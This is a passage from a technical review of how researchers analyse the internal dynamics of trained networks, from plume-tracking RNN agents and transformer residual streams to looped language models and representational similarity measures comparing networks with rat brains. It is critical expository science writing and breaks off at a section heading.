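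The agents flew in a two-dimensional arena of 12 by 10 metres with a wind of 0.5 metres per second. At each time step, an agent received the odour concentration and the two components of the wind relative to its body, and chose how sharply to turn and how fast to fly. Each agent had a recurrent network of 64 units and was rewarded mainly for reaching the odour source. Episodes lasted up to 300 steps, or 12 seconds. The researchers trained 14 networks and analysed the five that succeeded most often, so their results describe better-than-typical trackers.

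They divided the flights into three modes according to the time since the agent last smelled the odour:

| Mode | Time since last odour | Typical flight |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Under 0.5 s | Straight towards the source, or in and out of the plume's edge |
| Recovering | About 0.5 s or more | Large, irregular movements, usually across the wind |
| Lost | Over 1.0–1.5 s, depending on the agent | Spirals or side-to-side weaving |

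The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting the flights. The modes resemble the surges and sideways casts of real insects, although insects that lose a plume typically cast in widening sweeps and don't spiral. When the wind changed direction, the agents aligned themselves with the plume instead of flying straight into the new wind. Singh and colleagues predict that insects will do the same.

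The network state contained information about the past. A linear fit from the state to the average odour concentration over the previous 0.3 seconds had an *R*² of 0.91, and a fit to the frequency of odour encounters over about 1.9 seconds had an *R*² of 0.59. The researchers chose the window lengths that gave the best fits. An untrained network might do as well over 0.3 seconds, so the first result is weak evidence of learning. The activity also reflected the agent's heading and the time since it last met the plume.

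Singh and colleagues then tried to predict the agents' actions, sorted into six categories. Using current sensations alone, they were right 49–74% of the time, depending on the agent. Adding the four remembered variables raised this to 67–84%, and the time since the last encounter was always one of the two most useful variables. The agents' actions therefore depended on the past, but their networks might not use these four variables in that form.

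### The missing fixed points

Five to eight principal components accounted for 90% of the variance in the plume trackers' activity. When an agent was lost, its activity followed a loop resembling a limit cycle, a closed path that draws in nearby activity. During tracking, the activity formed a funnel, and during recovery it had no clear shape. Four of the five agents showed this pattern.

Singh and colleagues found no fixed points in any of the networks, although at least one must exist for any constant input. The units use tanh, so the update rule maps a cube of possible states continuously into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some state in the cube maps to itself. The search may have missed it, or it may be far from the states that the agents visit. Either way, fixed points didn't help explain what these agents were doing.

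The researchers instead calculated the Jacobian at each state along several flights, with the input set to zero. Most time constants were shorter than 12 steps, or half a second. The longest in each agent ranged from 57 to 117 steps, or 2.3 to 4.7 seconds. This agrees with a separate comparison, in which networks without recurrence, given 2 to 12 steps of past observations, did worse than the recurrent agents, especially when the wind changed direction.

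An earlier version of the study, *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021), also measured how quickly the activity changed. An agent's activity took longer to reach the "lost" region after the agent left the plume than to reach the "tracking" region after it entered. Flies show a similar asymmetry, taking about twice as long to start casting after losing an odour as to surge upwind after finding one.

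### Inputs that keep changing

A fixed point is a state where a network would settle if its input stopped changing. Fixed-point analysis is reasonable for Driscoll and colleagues' tasks, and *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* attributes its success on them to their constant inputs. But an agent's input changes whenever the agent moves, and Driscoll and colleagues warn that their analysis may not capture tasks such as tracking.

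Researchers have to choose a constant input, and the choice can be artificial. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) studied navigation agents that received their own last action as an input. To let the activity settle, the researchers fed the network the average of all four possible actions, which is not an action the agent could take. They could decode the agent's position from the settling activity at first, but accuracy began to fall after about 25 steps, which they took as a sign that the activity was moving toward irrelevant fixed points.

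Calculating the Jacobian at every step, as Singh and colleagues did, avoids this choice but makes the eigenvalues harder to interpret. When the Jacobian keeps changing, the fate of a deviation depends on the product of all the Jacobians, and the eigenvalues of each one can be a poor guide to it. Suppose that a two-unit network alternates between two Jacobians:

- *A* turns a deviation (*a*, *b*) into (2*b*, 0)
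- *B* turns a deviation (*a*, *b*) into (0, 2*a*)

Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice erases any deviation. But alternating them turns the deviation (0, 1) into (2, 0), then (0, 4), and it keeps quadrupling every two steps. The plume trackers' time constants are therefore only a rough guide to how long the networks retain information.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) add that even when a network has suitable fixed points, it can be hard to decide which one to use for the approximation at each moment.

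### Loops in the activity of newer agents

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, deal with changing inputs by treating the agent and its environment as one system, so that observations are part of the system instead of an outside input. The system's state includes the network's activations and the agent's surroundings. They trained agents on mazes and on video games such as CoinRun, using several recurrent architectures and two training methods. They had each agent attempt the same maze or level many times, returning it to the start between attempts without resetting its network state.

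After a few attempts, the agents settled on a way of solving the task, and their activity settled into a closed loop. When the researchers disturbed the agent's position or its network state, the activity soon returned to the loop. They measured this stability by running two copies of the system with a tiny difference δ₀ between them and calculating roughly

λ = (1/*K*) log(δ_K/δ₀)

where δ_K is the difference after *K* = 1,000 steps. A negative value means that the copies converged. Trained agents had mostly negative values, while untrained ones had positive values. Li and colleagues conclude that the loops are limit cycles and suggest that they help recurrent agents cope with unfamiliar environments.

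The loops may reveal little about how the agents solve the task. An agent that takes the same route on every attempt receives the same observations in the same order. If the network's earlier states gradually lose their influence, this repeated input will drive its activity round a loop whatever the network is computing. Li and colleagues explain the loops in much the same way. This could also explain their finding that agents with similar behaviour have loops of similar shape, since similar routes produce similar observations. The plume trackers' loops may have the same cause, because an agent flying in spirals senses the wind from each side in turn.

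The training method may also matter. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025), networks trained by reward to make decisions consistently developed oscillations, particularly when the evidence was ambiguous, while networks trained on the correct answers overwhelmingly settled into stable fixed points. If this holds generally, fixed-point analysis will tend to work less well on agents than on classifiers, where it has been most successful.

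Li and colleagues' comparison with untrained agents doesn't show whether the loops in activity come from the network or the route, because an untrained agent has no settled route to repeat. A fairer control would feed the trained agent's observations to an untrained network. Researchers could also hold the input constant for a plume-tracking agent that has lost the plume and check whether its activity keeps looping.

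## Activity trajectories in language models

A 32-layer transformer processing 500 tokens produces a grid of 16,000 states. Researchers can follow a trajectory up through the layers at one token, or along the text at one layer. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, calls layers, generated tokens and training a language model's three "clocks".

### From layer to layer

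In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tracked the residual stream through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model on 1,000 short passages of Wikipedia text from WikiText-2 and recorded the stream's 4,096 values at each passage's last token. Each of the 32 layers has an attention step followed by an MLP, a small network that processes every token separately. Recording before each step gave 64 snapshots per passage.

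They first tested whether individual units behave continuously by correlating each unit's activation in one snapshot with its activation in the next, across the passages. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. They found this surprising because nothing in the architecture ties a feature to a particular unit. However, each step adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. If the additions were uncorrelated with a unit's activation and had three-quarters of its standard deviation, the correlation would still be 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8. An untrained transformer might therefore show similar continuity.

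They also measured the stream's "velocity", the length of the change from one snapshot to the next. It was roughly constant in the early layers and increased most steeply in the last third, which they call acceleration. But the activations themselves also grew, and successive states pointed in increasingly similar directions.

Fernando and Guitchounts also found that the activations of individual units seemed to rotate. They plotted each unit's activation against its rate of change across layers and counted how many full circles the curve made. The average was 10.74 rotations, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They liken these curves to unstable periodic orbits.

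A random walk would rotate about as much. In a plot of rate of change against activation, a unit moves right while its activation rises and left while it falls, so any fluctuating quantity tends to circle clockwise. If the rate of change is calculated from the snapshots on either side, a random walk with independent, normally distributed steps turns by about 64° per step on average, or about 11 rotations over 64 snapshots. The shuffled-layer control could not reveal this problem because shuffling breaks the link between activation and rate of change.

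The claim of "attractor-like dynamics" is based on a perturbation test. The researchers projected the states onto their first two principal components and laid a grid of points over the plane. They replaced the model's state at a chosen layer with the state corresponding to each grid point, then followed it through the next 12 snapshots. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the trajectories tended to return towards the original path. After replacements at layer 0, they often ended up far away, and the effect was even more drastic at layer 31. The paper's abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, which fits poorly with the layer 0 result.

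The test used a single prompt, a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Each replacement also set everything outside the two plotted components to its average, so the change was far larger than it appears in the plots. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such large jumps may not show how a model responds to subtler changes. If they replaced only the last token's state, attention could have restored much of it by copying from the other tokens. The result would then show that the prompt contains redundant information and provide little evidence about attractors.

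### Adding an untrained model

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) included the control that their earlier study lacked. They analysed Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and OLMo 3 7B, and compared OLMo before training with two later checkpoints. They calculated Jacobians for every layer, treating each layer as one time step.

About 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobians were complex, which indicates rotation. The researchers conclude that trained transformers route information through rotations at every depth. However, the percentage alone is not evidence of learned structure, because a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of normally distributed random numbers has on average about √(2 × 4,096/π), or 51, real eigenvalues, which leaves 98.8% complex.

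The comparison with untrained OLMo gives more informative results. To see how a change at the first layer affects the last, the researchers multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers. They summarised the product by its effective rank,

exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

Here σᵢ is the factor by which the product stretches direction *i*. The effective rank fell from about 326 to about 42 during training, and it was 6.7 in trained Llama. Training therefore concentrates the network's sensitivity in a few directions.

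Effective rank doesn't limit how many independent features the model can pass from input to output, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe it as an upper limit. A network that amplified one direction a hundredfold and passed 99 others on unchanged would have an effective rank of about 1.1, even though all 100 directions would survive. The researchers also calculated each Jacobian for one token in isolation, which leaves out everything attention brings in from the rest of the text.

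They then related the Jacobians to the network's "topology". They linked each unit to the 20 units whose activity correlated most strongly with its own, and divided the resulting graph into communities. They asked whether changing a boundary unit, which has links to several communities, affects the next layer more than changing a unit with links to only one.

| Model | Layers where boundary units had significantly more effect | Median effect size (Cohen's *d*) |
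|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0 of 32 | About 0 |
| OLMo, step 471,000 | 14 of 32 | 0.124 |
| OLMo, end of pretraining | 24 of 32 | 0.248 |
| Llama | 16 of 32 | 0.131 |

Training clearly produced this relationship in OLMo, but it is weak. An effect size of 0.248 means that a randomly chosen boundary unit would have more effect than a randomly chosen non-boundary unit only about 57% of the time. In Gemma, boundary units had significantly more effect in 4 of 42 layers and significantly less in 13. Even in untrained OLMo, the communities as a whole matched the structure of the Jacobians better than random groupings did, so this match is partly due to the architecture.

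### Do trajectories beat a probe at one layer?

If the path through the layers contains useful information about a model's reasoning, a detector that uses the path should do better than a linear probe at one layer. Damirchi and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, reported that it does. Their detector uses only displacements, the differences between successive layers:

*d*ₜ,ℓ = *h*ₜ,ℓ₊₁ − *h*ₜ,ℓ

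Here *h*ₜ,ℓ is the state at token *t* and layer ℓ. A probe can exploit the wording of an answer, so the subtraction is meant to remove whatever stays the same between layers.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) retested this detector on three models. The researchers ran each model on multiple-choice questions, once per candidate answer, and counted how often a detector gave the correct answer the highest score. They trained each detector on one benchmark and tested it on eight. The linear probe used the single layer that did best on validation data. The displacement detector was an LSTM that processed the displacements of all tokens and layers.

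The researchers also built a combined detector, which adds two kinds of information about the states themselves at six layers. The first is each state's direction from the origin, as distinct from the direction in which the trajectory moves. The second is a coarse "region", one of 128 codes that the detector learns to assign to an answer's final token.

| Model | Linear probe (%) | Displacements only (%) | Combined (%) |
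|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.8 | 68.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 74.1 | 71.6 | 82.2 |

These figures average over three training benchmarks. Displacements alone did better than the plain probe on one model, about equally well on another and worse on the third.

The combined detector beat the single-layer probe by a wide margin, but movement may have little to do with this. In a variant that scored each part separately, the direction part alone chose the right answer to 73.2% of the science questions in the ARC-Challenge benchmark, compared with 59.4% for the displacement part and 75.1% for all three parts together. On one set of factual statements, direction alone scored 69.5% and the full combination only 57.2%. Displacements were the most useful part on VitaminC, a benchmark for judging whether evidence supports a claim. A static probe with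 access to the same six layers and the same tokens would be a better baseline, since the single-layer probe had much less information.

Subtracting one state from the next can make some information easier to use, but it discards other information and, like any processing, can't add any. On ARC-Challenge, the subtraction removed nearly all trace of an answer's wording, but lowered accuracy on the training benchmark from 69.0% to 62.2%.

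A simpler baseline, choosing the answer that Llama gave the highest probability, beat the combined detector by 5 to 14 points on all three sets of factual completions. It did much worse on the reasoning benchmarks, averaging 55.1%.

### Is depth a kind of time?

A recurrent network applies the same rule at every step. A transformer's layers each have their own weights:

*h*ℓ₊₁ = *h*ℓ + *f*ℓ(*h*ℓ)

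The main objection to this research comes from the subscript on *f*. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer as a family of maps, one for each layer, instead of one rule that stays the same over time. *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016) had already pointed out that networks with residual connections are time-invariant systems only if their layers share weights.

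Suppose the state is a single number, and one layer maps *h* to 0.5*h* + 1 while the next maps it to 0.5*h* + 3. The first layer has a fixed point at 2 and the second has one at 6. A state of 2 passes through the first layer unchanged, but the second moves it to 4, so the network settles at neither fixed point. Attractors are also defined by long-run behavior, but a transformer stops after its last layer. Farid notes that language models have between 6 and about 100 layers, so researchers need versions of these concepts that apply to a finite number of steps.

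Some of the ideas still apply after this change. Both layers in the example halve the distance between any two states, so ten such layers would shrink a disturbance to about a thousandth of its size, wherever the state was heading. A researcher can therefore measure whether disturbances shrink or grow without claiming that an attractor exists. If the recovery in *Transformer Dynamics* holds for more prompts, it would be better described as a shrinking disturbance. Shrinking is not a general rule, however, since Farid found that training made the layers of the Pythia models stretch small disturbances more.

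Mathematicians have proved that tokens in simplified transformers gather into clusters as depth increases. This clustering is perhaps the nearest thing to an attractor. Farid checked for it in GPT-2 by measuring how closely the tokens' states align, from 0 (no common direction) to 1 (perfect alignment). With random weights, alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. The theory therefore described the network quite well when its weights were random, but poorly after training.

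Another possible reply is that the layers might follow nearly the same rule in practice. In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) fitted a single matrix *A* to all the layers of Qwen2.5-3B, so that *h*ℓ₊₁ ≈ *Ah*ℓ. Their method comes from Koopman theory, which describes a nonlinear system by a linear rule for functions of its state. They fitted a separate matrix for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, using 100 questions per subject.

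The matrices predicted the next layer's state with an average error of 18.4% of its length. They explained about 99% of the variance in the middle of the network, but failed at the first layer and did moderately well at the last. Most of this apparent success comes from the residual connection, which keeps successive states so similar that predicting no change also works well. The results are therefore weaker support for a single rule than they seem. On five subjects, the matrices had an error of 19.0%, compared with 24.5% for predicting no change. By the paper's formula for variance explained, 1 − error², these errors correspond to about 96% and 94%.

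Kayal and Dashti also used the 50 most important directions of each matrix as a "fingerprint" of the subject. For 72% of subjects, the most similar fingerprint belonged to a subject in the same broad category, such as the humanities, compared with 24% by chance. Fingerprints from two halves of a subject's questions matched 97% of the time. The differences between subjects are therefore real, but may be unrelated to dynamics. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the fingerprints with simpler summaries, such as the average state for each subject, which might separate the subjects equally well. They also did not test whether the model uses these directions.

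### Looped models

The objection does not apply to looped models, which pass the residual stream through the same block of layers many times. Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced one of these, Huginn, in 2025. It feeds the original input back in on every pass, so its state follows

*z*ᵣ₊₁ = *F*(*z*ᵣ, *x*)

where *r* counts the passes and *x* is the input. This is a recurrent network with a constant input, the case for which fixed-point analysis works best.

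Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four looped models on 256 school mathematics problems. They ran each model for 128 passes and measured how quickly its states approached its final state. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to loop all settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

After the model settles, each layer in the block still changes the state, but the state returns to the same place at the end of every pass. The residual stream therefore follows a fixed cycle, with a separate fixed point for each layer. Attention patterns also repeat from pass to pass.

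To find out what makes a loop stable, Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer networks. Feeding the input back in on every pass made most designs stable, and no design was stable without it. The reason is clearest in the linear part of the update, *z*ᵣ₊₁ = *Az*ᵣ + *Bx*, where deviations shrink if the largest eigenvalue of *A* is below 1 in magnitude. This eigenvalue is exactly 1 without the input, and it was 0.48 in the converted Llama. The full update also has a nonlinear part, so this condition alone doesn't guarantee stability.

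They then trained small models that differed only in this value, using about 8 passes on average and never more than 16. When the value was 0.25, predictions stayed equally good far beyond 16 passes, but when it was 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse. This is better evidence than most studies of ordinary transformers offer, because the researchers changed the dynamics and observed the effect on performance. Larger models show a similar pattern, with extra passes making Ouro worse but leaving Huginn as good or better.

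Once a model has reached a fixed point, further passes leave its state unchanged. Blayney and colleagues say it is unclear whether settling into a fixed point helps reasoning or restricts it. Tokens also settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) studied this in Huginn, counting a token as settled once its state changed by less than 2% per pass. Later tokens could settle before earlier ones, and a token's position was only weakly correlated with how long it took to settle (0.14).

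### From token to token

A language model generates each new token by running the same network on the whole text so far. This text is the model's state, and because it grows with every token, the model never returns to an earlier state.

*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) applies two measures from research on sleep and anaesthesia to GPT-2-medium. Ugail and Howard recorded 128 units while the model generated 256 tokens. The first measure, the Hurst exponent, estimates how long fluctuations persist. It is 0.5 for uncorrelated fluctuations and about 0.6 to 0.8 in the waking brain. The second, metastability, is how much synchrony between units varies over time. The researchers scored each run by how close its Hurst exponent was to 0.7, standardised this score and the metastability, and averaged the two.

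| Condition (15 runs each) | Hurst exponent | Metastability | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompts | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 |
| Prompts to repeat a phrase | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 |
| Reasoning prompts, very random sampling | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 |
| Reasoning prompts, attention heads removed | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 |
| Reasoning prompts, noise added to weights | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 |

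The index was highest for reasoning, but only the difference between reasoning and very random sampling was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper reports a *t*-value of 2.48 for reasoning against repetition, but its published standard errors imply a value of about 7.9.

A more basic problem is that the index may only reflect the generated text, since repetitive text produces repetitive activity in almost any network. In the two damaged models, the damage was in layers 20 to 23, but the recordings came from layers 1 to 10. Activity passes upwards through the layers, so the damage could affect the recorded units only by changing which tokens the model produced. The natural control would be to calculate the same index from the word vectors of the generated text. The study also has no probe for comparison, so it doesn't show that the index can identify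 reasoning better than a decoder at one layer.

Repetition itself is a more promising subject. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, and Farid compares leaving such a loop to a particle escaping from a well. Suppose the model's score for the repeated token exceeds that of its nearest competitor by Δ. Temperature, *T*, controls the randomness of sampling, and the probability of choosing the competitor is approximately

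P(escape) ≈ exp(−Δ/*T*)

at low temperatures. In twelve loops in GPT-2, the escape probability followed this law closely. This is unsurprising because the law is nearly a restatement of the formula for sampling. The more interesting finding is that the gap Δ grows as the loop repeats and then levels off. With a constant gap and *N* chances to escape, an escape becomes likely when *T* is around Δ/ln *N*. For a gap of 5, this is about 1.1 for 100 chances and 0.54 for 10,000.

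### Decoding an ideal observer's beliefs

The trajectory from token to token is easiest to interpret when researchers know what it should look like. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), by Adam Shai and colleagues, trained transformers on token sequences from a known hidden Markov model, without showing them its hidden states. An observer who knows the Markov model but sees only the tokens can calculate the probability of each hidden state. The observer updates these probabilities, or beliefs, after every token, much as a filter updates a rat's estimated position from its neurons' spikes.

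For example, suppose a process has two states. State A produces "x" 80% of the time and state B produces it 20% of the time. After each token, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9. The observer starts out thinking both states equally likely. A first "x" raises the belief in A to 0.8, and the chance of a switch then lowers it to 0.74:

| Token | Belief that the process is now in A | Predicted probability that the next token is "x" |
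|---|---|---|
| x | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| x | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| y | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle. Each possible token maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside it. Repeating this produces copies within copies, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers recorded the residual stream at every position in many sequences and fitted a linear map from the activations to the beliefs. Under this map, the activations formed nearly the same fractal, and the match was closer when the transformer predicted tokens better.

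The transformer might contain something like these beliefs only because it needs them to predict the next token. In the two-state example, the predicted probability of "x" is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the belief in A, so either can be calculated from the other. Shai and colleagues also ran a harder test, using a process in which different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. There they found the beliefs spread over several layers instead of concentrated in the last.

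Piotrowski, Riechers, Filan and Shai later studied how attention computes these beliefs in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025). The observer updates its beliefs one token at a time, but attention combines information from all earlier tokens in parallel. When they modified the observer's calculation to work in parallel too, it predicted the distorted geometry they found after the first attention layer, which later layers refined.

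These experiments set a clearer standard than the other trajectory studies because the correct answer is known in advance and a decoder can fail to find it. They are hard to extend to ordinary language models because the hidden process behind natural text is unknown, so nobody can calculate what an ideal observer would believe.

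## Comparing representations across layers, networks and brains

Researchers rarely have an ideal observer's beliefs to check a network against, but they can compare it with another network or a brain. Since individual units don't correspond between systems, most similarity measures compare how each system arranges the same stimuli or behaviours.

### Representational similarity analysis

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008. It has three steps:

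1. Record both systems in the same *M* conditions, such as *M* pictures or *M* kinds of movement, and average each system's activity within each condition.
2. Within each system, calculate the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of conditions. A common choice is one minus the correlation between the two patterns. This gives an *M* × *M* matrix of distances.
3. Correlate the distances in one matrix with the corresponding distances in the other.

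The two systems can have different numbers of units, because the third step uses only distances. Suppose that two networks have these distances between four movements:

| Pair of movements | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, run | 1 | 2 |
| Run, jump | 3 | 3 |
| Walk, jump | 4 | 5 |
| Jump, rear | 5 | 4 |
| Run, rear | 8 | 7 |
| Walk, rear | 9 | 9 |

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, use Kendall's rank correlation for the third step. It checks whether each pair of distances has the same order in both networks. Here 14 of the 15 pairs do and one does not, so the score is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87.

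Two systems can have a high similarity score even if they represent different things. For example, if every bird in a set of pictures is in front of a blue sky, a network that sorts the pictures by background could match a brain that sorts them by animal.

### Linear centred kernel alignment

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses similarities instead of distances. Let *X* and *Y* be the two tables of activity, with a row for each condition and each column's mean subtracted. The similarity tables are *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ, and

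CKA = Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

The CKA score runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't change if a network's activity is rotated or all scaled equally, but it does depend on the relative strength of the network's signals. Suppose a brain region carries two unrelated signals of equal amplitude, and a network carries the same two signals but one has ten times the amplitude of the other. CKA is then 101/√(2 × 10,001), or 0.71, even though a linear decoder could extract both signals from either system.

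CKA scores are also too high when there are few conditions and many units. If the activity in the two systems is random and independent, all conditions are about equally far apart in each system, so the two similarity tables look alike. With *N* units in each system and *M* conditions, the CKA score is roughly *N*/(*N* + *M*), which is 0.91 for 1,000 units and 100 conditions. RSA would give an average score near zero. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that comparisons between networks and brains usually have many more units than conditions.

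### A simulated rat that learned four tasks

*Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) used these measures to compare the layers of a single network. The network moved a simulated rat body, which was based on measurements of laboratory rats and had 38 controllable degrees of freedom. The network received 64-by-64-pixel images from a camera on the head, along with joint angles, touch signals from the paws and other information about the body.

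One network learned four tasks:

- running along a corridor and jumping over gaps
- collecting orbs in a maze
- climbing out of a hilly bowl
- touching an orb twice, 800 milliseconds apart, with a tolerance of 100 milliseconds

The agent had to infer its current task from what it saw. Its network had a recurrent "core", followed by a "policy" module of one to three recurrent layers that chose the movements.

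Merel and colleagues recorded 25 trials per task from each version of the network. Because behaviour is continuous, they grouped each type of movement measurement into 50 clusters and averaged the network's activity within each cluster. They then used CKA to compare the similarities between activity patterns with the similarities between movements.

The policy layers matched fast movements, on a scale of fractions of a second, better than the core did. The core matched movements moderately well, and slow ones better than fast ones. The core's activity differed greatly between tasks, while the policy layers represented shared behaviours similarly across some tasks. This similarity was greatest in networks with only one policy layer.

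The division between core and policy results partly from the design. The core learned only by predicting future reward, and the researchers blocked the policy's training signal from reaching it. The policy also received information about the body directly. Merel and colleagues therefore treat the division as a check that their methods could recover a known structure. They also found that the policy layers resembled behaviour and posture more than the forces on the joints. This finding is more informative, because the network's final output was commands to the body.

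The researchers also found that units became active one after another between the two taps on an orb. They had sorted the units by the time of their peak activity, which makes even random activity look like a sequence, so the better evidence is that the sequences recurred each time the agent performed the behaviour.

To test the layers' roles, they silenced selected units by holding them at their average activity. Silencing 64 of the 128 units in the last policy layer disrupted a spinning jump that the agent used to reach orbs. Silencing core units left the jump intact, but the agent sometimes missed the orb. Replaying activity recorded during a spin sometimes made the agent spin, and did so more reliably in layers closer to the output. These experiments support the division of roles much more directly than the CKA scores do, although the silencing covered only two training runs and two behaviours.

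### Imitating real rats

Five years later, *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2024) compared a network of this kind with real brains. The researchers tracked freely moving rats while recording from the motor cortex and the sensorimotor striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. They then used reinforcement learning to train a network to make a simulated rat body copy the real rats' movements.

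The network's activity predicted the activity of the real neurons better than any feature of the rats' movements did. Aldarondo and colleagues say this is consistent with both regions computing inverse dynamics, the forces needed to produce an intended movement. The network's internal variability also predicted how neural variability differed between behaviours. This internal variability made the network more robust, which fits the theory that a good controller corrects only the errors that interfere with its goal.

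*Author Correction* (2025) reports a bug that had dropped some spikes and led to many usable neurons being excluded. Fixing it raised the number of neurons from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex. The effects remained about the same size, which is reassuring, although the added neurons came from the same recordings.

We learn more about rats than about the network from this study. A network has to find suitable forces to make a physical body copy a movement, so it is unsurprising that this one learned something like inverse dynamics. Predicting neurons from its activity doesn't show how it finds those forces. The better predictions also may not depend on inverse dynamics, because the network's units combine many movement features in nonlinear ways, and that alone could improve the predictions. An untrained network with the same inputs would also combine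 these features, so it would be a useful control.

### Agents and the rat hippocampus

*Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* (Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for memory, using recordings of 612 neurons from the hippocampus of rats in a T-shaped maze. In some blocks of trials, the reward always required the same turn (an egocentric rule). In others it stayed in the same place, so the correct turn depended on whether the rat started from the north or the south (an allocentric rule).

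The researchers trained agents on a grid version of the maze. The agents could see only a 3 by 3 area, so they lost sight of the cues near the start before they had to turn. An agent with a recurrent layer of 50 units learned both rules. An agent with an ordinary layer of the same size learned to always turn right, which was correct in three of the four combinations of rule and starting point.

The researchers compared activity using demixed PCA, a version of PCA that separates variation due to different task variables. They extracted components for the rule, the passage of time and whether the choice was correct, and measured how far each agent's components were from the rats'. The recurrent agent was significantly closer for rule and time, but the agents did not differ significantly for whether the choice was correct. Interactions between variables accounted for 17% of the variance in the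 rats, 13% in the recurrent agent and 37% in the other agent.

The agent without recurrence is a poor comparison because it failed half of the allocentric task. The researchers also trained agents that could see the whole maze, and these learned both rules with or without recurrence. The recurrent agent with full vision matched the rats' rule and time components less well than the recurrent agent with limited vision, so solving the task was not enough to produce the closer match. However, the recurrent agent with full vision was slightly closer to the rats in how long it spent in each part of the maze.

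The main finding about the agent is that its network state separated the two rules, and that this separation disappeared when the researchers removed the cues. The agent had an easier problem than the rats because the researchers gave it a separate output layer for each rule and switched between the layers.

### Different measures, different rankings

*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) points out that researchers often assume a network that predicts brain data better is a better model of the brain's mechanism. That assumption would be hard to defend even if every measure ranked the networks the same way. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites two 2024 studies, by Soni and colleagues and by Ahlert and colleagues, in which the ranking of the same models changed with the measure used.

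Such reversals are easy to construct, for example by comparing the earlier brain region, which has two equal signals, with two networks. The first network carries both signals perfectly, but one is ten times as strong as the other. The second carries them at equal strength, but its version of one signal correlates only 0.8 with the brain's.

| Network | Average correlation of linear predictions with the brain | CKA |
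|---|---|---|
| Both signals exact, unequal strength | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Equal strength, one signal noisy | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Linear prediction scores the first network higher, while CKA scores the second higher. Both results are correct, because linear prediction measures what information is available and CKA also depends on how strongly each signal is represented.

Bo and colleagues compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets, using eight common similarity measures, to find out which measures reflect behaviour. CKA and Procrustes distance, which rotates one network's activity to fit the other's as closely as possible, best separated trained from untrained models and agreed best with similarities in behaviour. Linear prediction, which is popular in neuroscience, agreed only moderately with behaviour and did not visibly separate trained from untrained models on one of the tasks.

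In this study, the researchers measured "behaviour" by training a linear classifier on each model's activity and comparing the classifiers' answers and mistakes. Their results therefore concern what a decoder can do with the activity, which may differ from what the model does with it.

According to Bo and colleagues, *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusted artificial data to resemble brain activity and obtained high scores on both CKA and linear prediction, even though the data did not encode the variables relevant to the task. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, argue that two networks can also get a low similarity score while representing the same features, because they distribute those features over their units differently.

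Some researchers want to base the choice of measure on biology. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes comparing a model with a brain using the same kind of mapping needed to match one animal's brain to another's. This is a sensible standard for models of the brain, but it offers little guidance for comparing two language models.

### The same solution in different shapes

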